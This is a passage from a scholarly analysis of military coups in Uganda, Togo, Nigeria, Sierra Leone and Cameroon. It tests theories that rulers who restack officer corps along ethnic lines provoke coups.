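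Amin soon turned on the men who had helped him to power. He began to purge Lugbara officers, and in March 1974 the chief of staff, Charles Arube, disappeared into custody. Arube was a Kakwa like Amin, but a Christian and close to the Lugbara. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), whose appendix collects press and scholarly accounts of failed coups, describes how Lugbara soldiers from the Malire battalion stormed the military police headquarters and prison on the night of 23 March, apparently to free him. Loyal troops defeated them by morning, and Arube died. Mugabe, in *Senior army officers attempt to overthrow Amin*, instead writes that Arube planned the coup with Lieutenant-Colonel Elly Aseni. This may be the same Aseni who helped save Amin in 1971 by raising the alarm from the officers' mess.

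Both versions fit Harkness's theory, because the rebels came from a group that Amin was pushing out and that still had troops in the capital. The evidence on other attempts is weaker. In November 1974, members of a commando unit that Amin had created fought loyal troops at a Kampala barracks. Diplomats said the men had gone three months without pay and were short of food. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* classifies the fighting as an attempt to prevent ethnic narrowing, although its research did not establish any mutineer's name, rank or ethnicity. A mutiny over pay seems at least as likely.

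None of these attempts succeeded. Amin fell in 1979 because he lost a war with Tanzania, whose army and allied Ugandan exiles drove him out.

### The coups of 1980 and 1985

The exiles' new army was also divided. It combined Acholi and Langi forces loyal to Obote with fighters from western Uganda under Yoweri Museveni. The first two presidents after Amin, Yusuf Lule and Godfrey Binaisa, were Baganda with hardly any soldiers of their own. Lule wanted to recruit from all groups in proportion to their size. The policy was meant to be fair, but it would have brought in many Baganda and so threatened the existing soldiers much as favouritism would have. Lindemann considers it the main reason Lule lost office, since both factions in the army stood to lose from it.

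Binaisa removed Museveni from the defence ministry and then sacked the army's chief of staff, David Oyite-Ojok, a Langi and one of Obote's most important supporters. The Military Commission, which the armed factions dominated, overthrew Binaisa on 11 May 1980. Obote returned to the presidency after a disputed election that December.

This time the army split between Obote's own Langi and the Acholi. Obote estimated that the Acholi made up about 60 per cent of the armed forces and the Langi 20 per cent. When Oyite-Ojok died in a plane crash in 1983, Obote replaced him with another Langi, Lieutenant-Colonel Smith Opon Acak, passing over more senior Acholi officers. He also began to bring in officers from his party, which threatened the existing hierarchy. The Acholi came to believe he meant to get rid of them, and on 27 July 1985 two Acholi commanders, Tito Okello and Bazilio Okello, overthrew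 him.

There is less evidence that Obote actually restacked the army before the 1985 coup than before the 1971 one. One of the Okellos commanded the army, the prime minister was an Acholi, and the Acholi and Langi held equal shares of the most important ministries. The Acholi plainly resented the promotion, and they may have been right about what would come next, but Obote had not yet done much to remove them. His second government also had two well-equipped paramilitary forces, but they did not keep him in power.

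### Lindemann's explanation

Lindemann explains the same events by comparing which groups controlled the government with which controlled the army, rating each institution as biased, polarised or balanced. He expects a high risk of a coup when the groups that control the army are shut out of government, or when government and army are both polarised. A government balanced among many groups reduces the danger from a polarised army, because officers have more trouble justifying a coup and finding civilian allies.

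| Period and ruler | Government | Army | Expected risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–66, Obote | Polarised | Polarised | High | Obote's self-coup |
| 1966–71, Obote | Balanced | Polarised | Medium | Successful coup |
| 1971–79, Amin | Biased | Biased the same way | Low | Eight failed attempts |
| 1979–80, Lule and Binaisa | Biased towards the Baganda | Polarised between other groups | High | Successful coup |
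| 1980–85, Obote | Balanced | Polarised | Medium | Successful coup |
| From 1986, Museveni | Biased | Biased the same way | Low | One failed attempt by 2010 |

On this account, Amin kept power because his own people held both the army's strategic units and the government. In 1977 people from West Nile, Nubians and Sudanese held 75 per cent of the core posts in government. Other groups could plot coups, but they had no access to the units needed to succeed. Lindemann explains Museveni's long rule the same way. In 2007 the Banyankole, Museveni's ethnic group, were 10 per cent of the population but held 43.5 per cent of the top 23 army posts. Baganda held another 26 per cent, but none of the seven most important posts.

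The scheme separates the governments that fell from those that did not, but it covers only six periods in one country. Lindemann calls his comparison with Zambia, which never had a successful coup, a "plausibility probe" and not a test. Two of the three coups that removed a head of government came in periods of only medium risk. He attributes the first of these, Amin's in 1971, partly to the conflict with Buganda, which had lost Obote so much goodwill that his broad cabinet did not protect him. That explanation is reasonable, and many Baganda did celebrate the coup, but ethnic composition did not predict it. Lindemann's figures for the army cover only selected years, so for 1971, 1980 and 1985 he relies on other historians' descriptions.

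The scheme also does not explain much about timing. The army was polarised from 1966 to 1971, but Obote did not lose power until three months after he demoted Amin. The 1980 coup followed the sacking of a chief of staff. Lindemann reports all this, and writes that some officers who tried to overthrow Amin saw the growing bias towards Kakwa and Nubians as a threat to their own positions. He and Harkness agree that taking power away from one ethnic group's officers is dangerous while they still have troops.

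### Attempts or successes

Lindemann and Harkness disagree about Amin because Lindemann looks at whether officers succeeded in removing a ruler, while Harkness looks at whether they tried. By Lindemann's measure, Amin's regime was safe from coups. Harkness calls it one of the most unstable in Africa's history, with "at least seven" coup attempts.

Even the number of attempts is uncertain. Lindemann's text gives Uganda eight failed attempts, but his table lists nine, with eight against Amin between July 1971 and June 1977 and one against Museveni in April 1988. The text may have left out the 1988 attempt. Marshall, in *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, lists only two against Amin, in March 1974 and September 1975. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* also lists two, in March and November 1974. Only the March 1974 attempt is in all three lists.

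Much of the gap probably comes from how strictly each list separates an attempt from a plot, a mutiny or a rumour. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours partly because governments have reason to invent them, as Amin did while he was purging his army. The problem extends beyond Uganda. When Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 reported coups from fourteen earlier datasets, nearly two-thirds proved unverifiable, impossible to tell apart from other entries, or not coups at all.

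Soldiers tried to overthrow Amin about once a year if the count of eight attempts is right, or about once every four years if the count of two is right. Obote's first government faced one attempt in just over eight years, and it succeeded. Neither count for Amin suggests that a shared bias in government and army discouraged attempts, though that bias may well explain why they failed.

Lindemann's figures showing that shared bias in Amin's army and core ministries come from 1977 and 1979, near the end of the regime. Averaged over all eight years, people from West Nile and foreigners held only about half of the core government posts, and the Baganda held a fifth, so the government must have been much more mixed at the start. Seven of the eight attempts in his table took place before 1977. They look more like resistance while Amin was still building an ethnic army than attacks on a finished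 one.

Museveni's experience supports the same conclusion. Lindemann puts Museveni's regime in the same category as Amin's, but his table shows only one coup attempt against it in 24 years. Museveni had won a guerrilla war with an army whose commanders were already mostly Banyankole, and he brought that army to the capital. Amin had to create such an army by removing officers from one that other groups still partly controlled. Museveni also had about thirty separate security organisations and far more thorough political education in the army, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of restacking. But both regimes were ethnically biased, so it is hard to explain the difference by ethnic bias alone.

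## Togo in 1963 and Nigeria in 1966: two disputed cases

In Uganda, Obote demoted West Nile officers and built up Langi units before Amin overthrew him. Lists of African coups with an ethnic cause often include Togo and Nigeria beside Uganda, but it is hard to find anything comparable in Togo, where the men who killed the president in 1963 were trying to get into the army. Nigeria had two coups in 1966. Southern officers, most of them Igbo, led the first, and northern officers led the second. Only the second looks much like a response to the fear of being replaced.

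### Olympio's army of 250

Sylvanus Olympio led Togo to independence from France in 1960. His support was strongest among the Ewe in the south, and the main ethnic divide in Togolese politics was between the Ewe and the Kabye of the north. France had governed Togo under a United Nations trusteeship that allowed it to raise only volunteer contingents there, so Olympio had to create a national army, and he wanted a cheap one. Skinner (2019), in *West Africa's first coup*, puts the army at about 250 men in 1963, in a country of under two million people that also had a gendarmerie and a separate guard force.

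After the Algerian war ended in March 1962, Togolese soldiers who had fought for France came home with combat experience but no jobs. Many of them were Kabye. The French government was slow to pay their pensions, and some of their compatriots resented them for helping to suppress independence movements elsewhere. The veterans wanted Olympio to form a second battalion for them, and he refused.

According to Time's *Togo*, published within days of the coup, a jobless former sergeant named Emmanuel Bodjollé organised a conspiracy with thirty other non-commissioned officers. Olympio tore up their last request, to admit at least 60 of the best-qualified veterans, which would have enlarged the army by about a quarter.

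The rebels broke into Olympio's house shortly after midnight on 13 January 1963. He jumped out of a window and hid in a parked car in the grounds of the American embassy next door, where they found him in the morning. One of them, Sergeant Étienne Eyadéma, told journalists two days later that he had shot the president. Later that day the rebels' committee said Olympio had been trying to escape, but Skinner found evidence against this in American embassy files. At ten past seven the vice-consul, watching from a building across the street, had seen Olympio standing near the embassy gate in shorts and a vest while soldiers guarded the street. Olympio was not trying to get away. The doctor who dealt with the body reported bayonet wounds as well as gunshot wounds.

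Nicolas Grunitzky, Olympio's brother-in-law and long-time political opponent, became provisional president three days after the killing. He immediately announced that he would triple the size of the army to make room for the veterans. This would have added about 500 places, enough for only half of the 1,000 veterans reported by the magazine *West Africa*, but far more than the 60 places Olympio had refused.

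### Three explanations for the coup

Skinner traces three explanations of the coup that politicians, diplomats and journalists were already discussing in January 1963. The simplest was that soldiers and veterans acted for themselves, over pay and jobs. The political scientist Samuel Decalo later took up this explanation in a general theory that African coups come from soldiers' ambitions and rivalries more than from the state's weaknesses.

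Others suspected France. Olympio had defeated the politicians the French administration preferred, including Grunitzky, and in late 1962 he announced plans to leave the franc zone, the group of countries whose currencies were tied to the French franc. François-Xavier Verschave, a French critic of his country's Africa policy, argued in 1998 that Olympio's French security adviser, Georges Maîtrier, had been in direct contact with Bodjollé and Eyadéma in the days before the coup. One of the rebels later claimed that Maîtrier had offered Eyadéma money to get rid of the president. Members of Olympio's household said that the soldiers who broke in used his telephone to tell the French ambassador that Olympio was not there.

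The claim about money was made after the event, and nothing corroborates it. The historian Alexander Keese searched the French archives thoroughly and found no proof that Paris had tried to topple Olympio, and no sign that it had told the ambassador to do so. The ambassador disliked Olympio, but he also worried that Ghana might annex Togo if the government fell, which gave him a reason to be careful.

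The third suspect was Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, who had said publicly that Togo could become his country's "seventh region". Each government accused the other of sheltering plotters. It was never obvious why Nkrumah, a radical, would have wanted the conservative Grunitzky in power, but Skinner found a letter in the Ghanaian archives showing that the two men had met in Accra in November 1962. She also found a treaty that Nkrumah proposed to the new government after the coup, with a secret annex that would have given Ghana much of Togo's sovereignty. These documents show that Nkrumah was willing to work with Olympio's opponents and tried to take advantage of his death, but not that he arranged it.

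Skinner does not claim to have proved that anyone other than soldiers and veterans was responsible, but she points out that their grievances made a very convenient explanation. It helped the new government avoid an international inquiry, and it suited both France and Ghana. On 25 January a French official told the American embassy in Paris that a widely publicised investigation would serve no purpose. The United States, which had been friendly with Olympio, did not press the matter.

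The soldiers' explanation still has the best evidence. The veterans had made a specific demand, Olympio had rejected it, and his successor promptly granted a larger version of it. A foreign government may have encouraged them or failed to stop them, but that would not tell us much about why they were angry. None of the three explanations involves a ruler replacing his officers.

### Restacking or exclusion?

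Maggie Dwyer interviewed former mutineers for *Soldiers in Revolt* (2017), a study of army mutinies in West Africa, and found that ordinary soldiers usually rebel over pay, living conditions and what they see as unfair treatment by their superiors. She argues that soldiers with no other access to their leaders often mutiny to make themselves heard. Her findings are a reason not to treat every revolt by soldiers of one ethnic group as an ethnic revolt. If most of an army's sergeants come from the same region, a protest about sergeants' pay will look like a regional uprising even if nobody involved cares about region.

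Togo fits Dwyer's explanation better than Harkness's. The conspirators were sergeants and former sergeants who had first tried to negotiate, and after winning they gave the presidency to a civilian. Olympio was also refusing to pay for more soldiers of any kind. Neither Skinner nor Time reports that he gave the places the veterans wanted to Ewe recruits or dismissed serving Kabye soldiers. He was therefore keeping the veterans out of a new army rather than restacking an existing one.

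Ethnicity could still have made the exclusion harder to accept. The president, whose following was southern, had turned away men who were mostly northerners. They may well have thought he would have found the money for southerners, though this is a guess. To count Togo as a case of ethnic stacking, we would want evidence that members of the president's own ethnic group got the jobs.

The coup also fits poorly with the part of Harkness's theory about power. Harkness expects coups mainly from people who still have a place in the army to lose, and Bodjollé had none. He succeeded because the army was so small that thirty experienced men, with some sympathy from those still serving, could take the capital. By saving money on the army, Olympio had given the veterans their grievance and left himself with hardly anyone to defend him.

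Ethnic stacking came to Togo later, under Eyadéma, who seized power for himself in 1967 and kept it until his death 38 years later. Decalo thought that fear explained much of this, since any government of Olympio's old supporters would have tried him for murder. Eyadéma was Kabye and recruited heavily from his own people, who came to make up most of the army although they were a minority of the population. He probably did not have to remove many established officers to do this, because the army had already grown by absorbing northern veterans and had very few southern officers even in 1963.

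### Nigeria's officers before the coups

Nigeria's army was much larger, and its officers had been divided by region from the start. At independence in 1960 the country had three regions, dominated by the Hausa-Fulani in the North, the Yoruba in the West and the Igbo in the East, and each of these peoples had its own party. The Northern People's Congress (NPC) controlled the federal government under the prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa. Many southerners thought the real power lay with the party's leader, Ahmadu Bello, who had chosen to stay in the North as its premier.

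The British had recruited most of the ordinary soldiers in the North, but officers needed a secondary education, and secondary schools were far more common in the South. *Colonial Army Recruitment Patterns and Post-Colonial Military Coups d'État in Africa* (Ejiogu, 2007) reprints figures from two earlier studies of the army, by Robin Luckham and N. J. Miners. Of the first 57 men to join the officer corps, 37 came from the East and only eight from the North.

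Northern politicians set out to change this once in power. They introduced a quota for officer cadets, with half the places reserved for the North and a quarter each for the East and West, and they lowered the entry requirements. Bello toured secondary schools urging boys to enlist. Of the 216 officers who joined under the quota, 48 per cent were northerners and 31 per cent easterners. By 1966 the North and East had almost the same number of officers, 133 and 132.

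But they held different ranks. Luckham's figures show how the ranks were divided just before the first coup, though they seem to leave out most officers in non-combat posts.

| Rank, January 1966 | Igbo | Yoruba | Other southerners | Northerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel and above | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lieutenant colonel | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Major | 21 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Captain | 15 | 12 | 8 | 17 |
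| Lieutenant | 20 | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| Second lieutenant | 42 | 32 | 23 | 70 |

Two-thirds of the majors were Igbo because most of the men who joined in the second half of the 1950s were Igbo, and by 1966 they had reached that rank. The northerners who joined under the quota were still mostly lieutenants. An Igbo major could see from the ranks below him that his group's share of senior posts would eventually fall.

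But it is debatable whether the government was stacking the army. The officer corps was unmatched, since the prime minister was a northerner and most officers were southerners. The quota favoured northerners, but it gave them a share of places roughly equal to their share of the country's population, and it changed who was recruited without requiring anyone to leave. *Today they are going to kill us* is probably right that the quota embittered rival groups of officers, but recruits took about a decade to become majors, so no serving major was about to lose his job because of it.

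Recruiting northerners was also not the same as recruiting the rulers' co-ethnics. Ejiogu points out that most northern officers and soldiers, many of them Christian converts from the region known as the Middle Belt, came from smaller peoples on the edges of the Hausa-Fulani heartland. Several of these peoples had long resisted Hausa-Fulani rule, and the NPC's own government had used the army against unrest among one of them, the Tiv.

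### The majors' coup of January 1966

In the early hours of 15 January 1966, a group of officers led by majors killed Balewa, Bello, Western premier Samuel Akintola, the federal finance minister and seven senior army officers. Major Chukwuma Nzeogwu took control in Kaduna, the northern capital. The coup failed in Lagos, the federal capital, where the army's commander, Major-General Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi, escaped and rallied troops against it.

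In his broadcast, Nzeogwu gave political reasons for the coup, naming the enemy as "political profiteers, swindlers" and officials who demanded bribes of ten per cent. Akintola had won a regional election that many Nigerians believed he had rigged, and parts of the West were close to anarchy. The opposition leader, Obafemi Awolowo, was in prison for treason. Siollun (2005), in *The Inside Story of Nigeria's First Military Coup*, writes that the plotters intended to free Awolowo and make him prime minister. Awolowo was Yoruba, so this plan fits poorly with the claim that the officers wanted the Igbo to rule Nigeria. Some of the same men had also planned a coup in 1964, during an earlier crisis over rigged elections, but cancelled it when rumours leaked out.

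Several scholars have nevertheless called it an "Igbo coup". Miners listed 26 officers who took part, of whom 22 were Igbo, four were Yoruba and none was from the North. Ejiogu replies that this is to be expected in an army whose middle ranks were mostly Igbo. That argument holds for the majors. About two-thirds of all majors were Igbo, so it is not surprising that seven of the eight on the list were.

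This explanation works much less well for the lower ranks. All five captains on the list were Igbo, but only 15 of the army's 52 captains were. If the plotters had picked five captains at random, the odds against choosing five Igbo would have been more than 800 to one. Even if every captain Luckham counted among the smaller southern groups was Igbo (the category does include some Igbo), the odds would still have been about 76 to one. Among second lieutenants, nine out of ten on the list were Igbo, compared with a quarter in the army as a whole.

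Coup plotters approach people they trust not to report them, and these tend to be old classmates and friends who speak their language. Seven of the Nigerian plotters had overlapped at Sandhurst, the British military academy. Ejiogu also argues that northern officers would have been dangerous to approach, since many owed their careers to the politicians the plotters wanted to remove. The list is therefore evidence that Igbo officers recruited mainly one another, but not of what they wanted.

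The choice of victims is more troubling. The plotters killed four of the army's five northern officers above the rank of major. The Igbo-speaking premiers of the East and the Mid-West (a fourth region created in 1963) survived, as did the Igbo officers commanding battalions in Lagos and Kano. The only Igbo officer to die was the quartermaster-general, Lieutenant-Colonel Arthur Unegbe. Ejiogu emphasises that the victims held powerful positions and that two were Yoruba. Nzeogwu, who was born in Kaduna and spoke better Hausa than Igbo, blamed his fellow plotters and said publicly that the southern half of the operation had been tribalistic.

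The best evidence that this was a preventive coup by men about to lose their posts would be a plan that Siollun describes. In this account, the government was preparing for a security crackdown in the West and was going to send Ironsi on indefinite leave and give his command to Brigadier Zakariya Maimalari, a northerner. At the same time, a northern deputy would replace the inspector-general of police, who was, like Ironsi, an easterner. Siollun gives no source for the plan, although the inspector-general was on leave in January and his deputy, Kam Salem, was standing in for him.

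Even if the plan existed, it is unlikely to have caused the coup. That would mean the plotters were protecting Ironsi from dismissal, but they intended to kill him. "General Ironsi was to have been shot, but we were not ruthless enough," Nzeogwu said afterwards. He accused Emmanuel Ifeajuna, the major in charge in Lagos, of bungling or ignoring that part of the agreement, so perhaps some of the Lagos plotters were less keen on killing Ironsi. But Ironsi put the coup down, which he would have been unlikely to do if the officers had been acting on his behalf. Two Igbo lieutenant colonels also helped to suppress it.

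The government's record also counts against the idea. When the last British commander left, he recommended a Yoruba brigadier as his successor, and the NPC government appointed Ironsi, an Igbo, instead. A government bent on restacking the army would have been unlikely to begin by giving the top job to a man it would later want to remove. (Maimalari was not a close ethnic ally of the prime minister either. He was Kanuri, from the far north-east.)

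Career rivalry is another possibility. *The Coup d'état and Its Effect on Army Cohesion* (Abdulrahman and Mang, 2017) describes three kinds of Nigerian officer. The most senior, such as Ironsi, had risen from the ranks under the British. A second group had trained at Sandhurst. A third had joined after university, where some colleagues thought they had learned to argue with everything. Adewale Ademoyega, a graduate and one of the January majors, despised the former sergeants at the top as "hand and glove with the politicians". The army had only 21 officers above the rank of major, and the plotters killed a third of them.

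That would have opened up many jobs, but the killings do not fit the quarrel very well. The plotters also killed Maimalari, who was one of the first Nigerians to graduate from Sandhurst and a hero to younger officers. Shared schooling probably explains how the group formed better than it explains the group's aims.

The political explanation for the January coup is the strongest. Anger at the government was widespread, the plotters had tried before, and they planned to put a Yoruba politician in charge afterwards. Ethnicity mattered a good deal in whom they recruited and, at least in Lagos, may have affected whom they spared. The explanation that they feared being replaced has the least evidence.

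### Ironsi and the northern officers

The surviving ministers handed power to Ironsi on 16 January. One of them, Shehu Shagari, later wrote that Ironsi told them the army was pressing him to take over and advised them to give way. The next day Ironsi negotiated Nzeogwu's surrender and agreed not to try the mutineers in a military court. Northern soldiers had lost their most senior officers and their political leaders. An Igbo general now ruled the country, and the killers, who were mostly Igbo, were in prison but had not been tried.

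Ironsi had to fill many posts quickly. His first appointments put Igbo or Igbo-speaking officers in command of four of the five main infantry battalions, according to *Operation 'Aure'*, Omoigui's account of the July coup, which draws on interviews and memoirs. Igbo officers had held only two of these commands on the day before the January coup, according to Siollun's list, and one of them was about to hand over to a northerner, Lieutenant-Colonel Yakubu Gowon. The change must have looked very much like restacking to a northern lieutenant.

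There was a more innocent explanation. One of the old battalion commanders was dead, and Ironsi had moved others to new jobs, including regional governorships. The obvious replacements were majors, and most majors were Igbo. He also made Gowon the army's chief of staff and appointed a northerner, Hassan Katsina, to govern the North. When northern soldiers of the 4th Battalion in Ibadan refused to serve under their new Igbo-speaking commander, who had played no part in the January coup, Ironsi replaced him with a Tiv officer within about four weeks.

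The promotions he made in May raised the same problem. Of the 25 majors who became substantive or temporary lieutenant colonels, 18 (72 per cent) were Igbo or Igbo-speaking, hardly more than the Igbo share of majors before the coup. Omoigui finds that none of the 18 was promoted before his turn. Five northerners were also promoted, although the army had had only two northern majors in January and three of the five were still captains by substantive rank. The Yoruba arguably had the most reason to complain, since they received one promotion while several eligible officers missed out. But promotions were supposed to be frozen at the time, and few northern officers were likely to check the results against a seniority list.

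On 24 May Ironsi issued Decree 34, which abolished the regions and created a single national administration with one civil service. Northerners feared that better-educated southerners would take the government jobs in the North, and the governor of the East heightened this fear the next day by announcing that Igbo civil servants would move to other regions on the basis of seniority. Riots broke out in northern cities on 29 May and killed at least 600 Igbo. The decree did not directly concern the army, but it made replacement by southerners seem possible in almost every other part of public life.

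Events inside the army were also becoming more alarming. In March, Ironsi had ordered that soldiers receive no ammunition, even for target practice. In July, the army depot at Zaria rejected many northern recruits, including the entire group from Sokoto province, and northerners alleged that southerners were getting the places. Ironsi then announced that the 4th Battalion would swap stations with a battalion in the East. The men had heard a rumour that Igbo engineers would derail their train, though Omoigui finds no basis for it.

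### The July counter-coup

Lieutenant-Colonel Murtala Muhammed led the northern plot. Joseph Garba, a fellow conspirator, later listed its aims as repealing Decree 34, putting the January plotters on trial, and giving proper honours to the dead, and did not mention promotions. Ironsi had promoted Muhammed in May, so Muhammed can hardly have been acting because he had been passed over.

Yet fear of what the Igbo officers might do next helped the plot spread. The conspirators recruited Garba by telling him that they had to pre-empt a second Igbo coup, supposedly called "Plan 15", that would finish off the northern officers. There is no good evidence that this plan existed. Ibrahim Babangida, a lieutenant who took part in the plot and later became Nigeria's military ruler, admitted, "I think we used that so as to gain support." Northern politicians encouraged the rumours and told young officers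 that they were cowards for not avenging their leaders.

Babangida's remark is a reason to be cautious about taking plotters' fears at face value, but it does not mean that nobody was afraid. Such a rumour helps plotters recruit only if the people who hear it believe it, and after January they had good reason to. The way the coup began shows how far the fear had spread among sergeants and corporals, who did not know about the plan.

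Muhammed had postponed the coup because he thought it had leaked. On the night of 28 July, Lieutenant-Colonel Gabriel Okonweze, the Igbo commander of the Abeokuta garrison, was warned of the plot but did not know of the postponement. He called his officers together, told them he would report no one, and had the soldiers woken to arm themselves against a surprise attack. A northern sergeant, Sabo Kole, heard an Igbo colleague going round the barracks telling men to fetch their weapons, and concluded that the Igbo were arming themselves to finish what they had begun in January. Kole had the armoury secured, armed northern soldiers and led them to the officers' mess, where they shot Okonweze and another officer, then killed a third as he drove up.

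Okonweze's attempt to prevent a coup had set one off. When Gowon phoned with orders to secure the garrison and await instructions, the junior northern officers there feared that he would have them arrested for the killings, so they decided to fight on until the government fell. Much the same thing happened at Malire barracks in Kampala five years later.

Soldiers of the 4th Battalion, who were supposed to be guarding Ironsi in Ibadan, surrounded the house where he was staying. They took away Ironsi and his host, Adekunle Fajuyi, the Yoruba governor of the West, and shot them both. Over the following days northern soldiers killed at least 213 officers and men across the country, most of them Igbo. Luckham's figures include no northerner among the dead. Gowon became head of state.

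The ethnic explanation is much stronger here than in January. The conspirators were northerners, the killers selected most of their victims by origin, and revenge was an openly stated motive. But ethnicity is difficult to separate from politics, since northerners shared the political demands for a trial and an end to Decree 34. Ejiogu argues that the rebels originally aimed to take revenge and then take the North out of Nigeria, and that they sought national power only after senior officers from the Middle Belt argued against secession. If so, many of the rebels were not trying to protect their careers in the Nigerian army, because they had been ready to leave it.

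Harkness's theory predicts that officers from a fallen ruler's group may strike before the new rulers purge them. The northern officers were in that position and could cite the new commands and the May promotions as evidence that a purge was coming. But Ironsi had not dismissed them, and the promotions had followed seniority. By the definitions used here, he inherited an unmatched officer corps and gave northerners several reasons to think he would restack it, but he did not clearly try to. July 1966 therefore counts as a restacking case only if the officers' fears are considered along with Ironsi's actions.

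Coding the January coup the same way would be harder to justify. A northern government had been changing the intake of cadets and may have been considering a new commander, but the men who overthrew it wanted to kill both the existing commander and his supposed replacement. The coup against Olympio in Togo fits least of all. A dataset that records only the ruler's group, the make-up of the army and the date of the coup could easily group all three coups with Uganda's in 1971.

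The killing of Igbo continued in the North after the coup, and in 1967 the East seceded as Biafra. At least one million people died in the civil war that followed, most of them from starvation, according to Campbell's *The Fiftieth Anniversary of Nigeria's First Military Coup*. Many of the Igbo officers who had survived the July coup fought for Biafra and no longer had a place in the federal army from which to attempt another coup.

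## Sierra Leone and Cameroon: the same policy with and without a mixed officer corps

The rulers of Sierra Leone and Cameroon fairly clearly set out to fill the officer corps with their own people, whereas it is doubtful that the governments of Togo and Nigeria ever tried to remake their armies this way. In Sierra Leone, Albert Margai did this in an army that already had officers from several ethnic groups, and soldiers then seized power three times within thirteen months. In Cameroon, Ahmadou Ahidjo had hardly any officers to replace, and he governed until he chose to retire in 1982.

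Harkness gives the two countries a full chapter of *When Soldiers Rebel*. Both rulers favoured their own ethnic group, but only Margai faced coups, so favouritism alone was not enough to cause them. Harkness argues that the deciding difference was the officers already in place. How far we can trust this explanation depends on how alike the countries were in other ways. The chapter compares their wealth and growth, but they also had very different politics and foreign allies.

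### Margai's new officers

Margai became prime minister in 1964, after the death of his brother Milton. The brothers were Mende, one of the country's two largest peoples. The other, the Temne, lived mostly in the north. The officer corps he inherited was mixed, with Mende making up 26 per cent. According to Harkness's article *The Ethnic Army and the State*, he took control of recruitment in 1966, and within a year Mende held 52 per cent of the commissions. The Sierra Leone Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the country's later civil war, gives the same two percentages in *Historical Antecedents to the Conflict* and adds that people saw the change as an attempt to "Mende-ise" the army.

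In numbers of men, the change was small. Ruth First counted fewer than fifty officers in 1968. If the total was about the same in 1966, Margai needed only about thirteen more Mende officers to get from 26 to 52 per cent. But in such a small corps, everyone would have known who was getting the commissions. Margai also rapidly promoted David Lansana until he commanded the whole army. (Some accounts call Lansana a Mende. The commission describes him as a Gola, from a smaller people, with ties to the Mende.)

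On 9 February 1967, five weeks before a general election, Margai announced that his government had uncovered a coup plot. He arrested eight officers, including the deputy commander, John Bangura, who was the only Temne among the army's six most senior men. Harkness's article dates the plot to January and describes a purge of Temne officers after it. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission is more suspicious of the announcement, which it lists among the steps Margai allegedly took to avoid losing the election, along with an abandoned bill to create a one-party state.

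If the plot was real, it is the clearest sign that Margai's recruitment policy drove officers to act. If he invented it, he was purging men who had not yet done anything. Either way, nobody openly tried to remove him, so the plot does not meet this report's definition of a coup attempt.

### Three coups in thirteen months

In the election on 17 March, Siaka Stevens's All People's Congress, which was strongest in the north and the capital, won 32 of the 66 ordinary seats. Margai's party won 28, and four of the six independents refused to support him. Chiefs were still to be elected to another twelve seats. If all twelve had backed Margai, he would have had 40 seats out of 78, a majority of two. But on 21 March the governor-general swore in Stevens without waiting for the chiefs to be elected. A Mende lieutenant, Samuel Hinga Norman, arrested Stevens and the governor-general during the ceremony,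 apparently on Lansana's orders, and Lansana declared martial law.

Two days later, other officers arrested Lansana. The commission calls them junior-ranking soldiers, while *Elections and Coups in Sierra Leone, 1967* describes them as senior army officers. They were probably mid-ranking. A table from Anton Bebler's *Military Rule in Africa*, reprinted in Japhet's *Military Coups and Military Regimes in Africa* (1978), gives the plotters' highest rank as major. They set up a National Reformation Council of army and police officers, which governed for just over a year.

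On 18 April 1968 sergeants and privates overthrew the council. TIME's *Sierra Leone*, published soon afterwards, attributed their revolt to low pay and poor living conditions. The mutineers called Bangura home from a post at the embassy in Washington to lead an interim government, and Stevens returned to office about nine days after the coup.

Harkness's article treats the coups of 1967 and 1968 together, but different people led them, probably for different reasons. The first fits the theory poorly because Lansana owed his career to Margai, who was not pushing him out. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that Lansana was trying to put Margai back in office. Bebler estimated that the plotting took about three days, which would mean that it began only after the vote.

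Bebler also coded the plotters' motives. He recorded political disagreement and pressure from civilians for the coup of 21 March, and political disagreement, self-promotion and other personal reasons for the coup of 23 March. He had a separate code for soldiers' fears about their own or the army's security, which he used for the 1966 coup in Ghana but not for either of these two. His codes are one scholar's judgement, but they do not suggest that the officers acted to avoid being replaced.

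The theory might explain Lansana's coup in another way. *Mocheregwa on Harkness, 'When Soldiers Rebel'* (2021) points out that Harkness also expects officers to resist a leader who tries to dismantle a predecessor's ethnic army. The officers Margai had favoured had reason to fear Stevens, who did later reverse the gains that people from the south and east had made under Margai. But according to TIME, Stevens had been prime minister for only ten minutes when the army deposed him, so he had not dismantled anything. Lansana may just have been loyal to Margai, who had promoted him. In that case, Margai's policy had produced the kind of commander he wanted, although Lansana kept control for no more than two days.

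The sergeants' coup fits the theory even less well, because officers were its targets, not its leaders. The soldiers did turn to Bangura, the most prominent victim of Margai's purge, but he was also one of the few senior officers who had been abroad while the council was in power.

### Stevens tries again

Stevens, who was a Limba, then remade the army himself. In March 1971 Bangura, by then its commander, tried to overthrow him and failed. Stevens brought in troops from neighbouring Guinea for protection and, according to Harkness's article, built an army dominated by Limba. Bangura's attempt fits the theory much better than the coups of 1967 and 1968 if Stevens had already begun to favour Limba over Temne officers. How far this had gone by March 1971 is uncertain, because much of the evidence concerns later years.

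In 1974, Stevens tied the army to the ruling party by making the army's head a member of parliament. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission describes a parallel force, the Internal Security Unit, that he recruited from the Limba and other small ethnic groups and armed more heavily than the army. He was so afraid of the regular soldiers that he denied them proper training. His party told the commission in 2003 that the coup of March 1967 had left it constantly expecting another. Stevens stayed in power until 1985, so a ruler could remake this army along ethnic lines and survive, at least with foreign troops at hand while he did it.

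### Ahidjo starts with an empty officer corps

Ahidjo, a Muslim from northern Cameroon, had led the government since 1958, two years before independence from France. France had not left him an established national officer corps. In August 1963, more than three years after independence, he spoke at a ceremony for only the second class of Cameroonian officer cadets. He could therefore give commissions to northerners without taking them from anyone.

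Harkness's article says Ahidjo built a northern officer corps under French protection. That protection was substantial, because France was already fighting a war in the country against the Union of the Populations of Cameroon (UPC), a nationalist movement that had taken up arms in 1956 after the colonial authorities banned it. Conchiglia, in *Ghosts of Kamerun*, writes that the French army and militias it had trained fought the UPC until 1971. The new Cameroonian army's main job was to help them.

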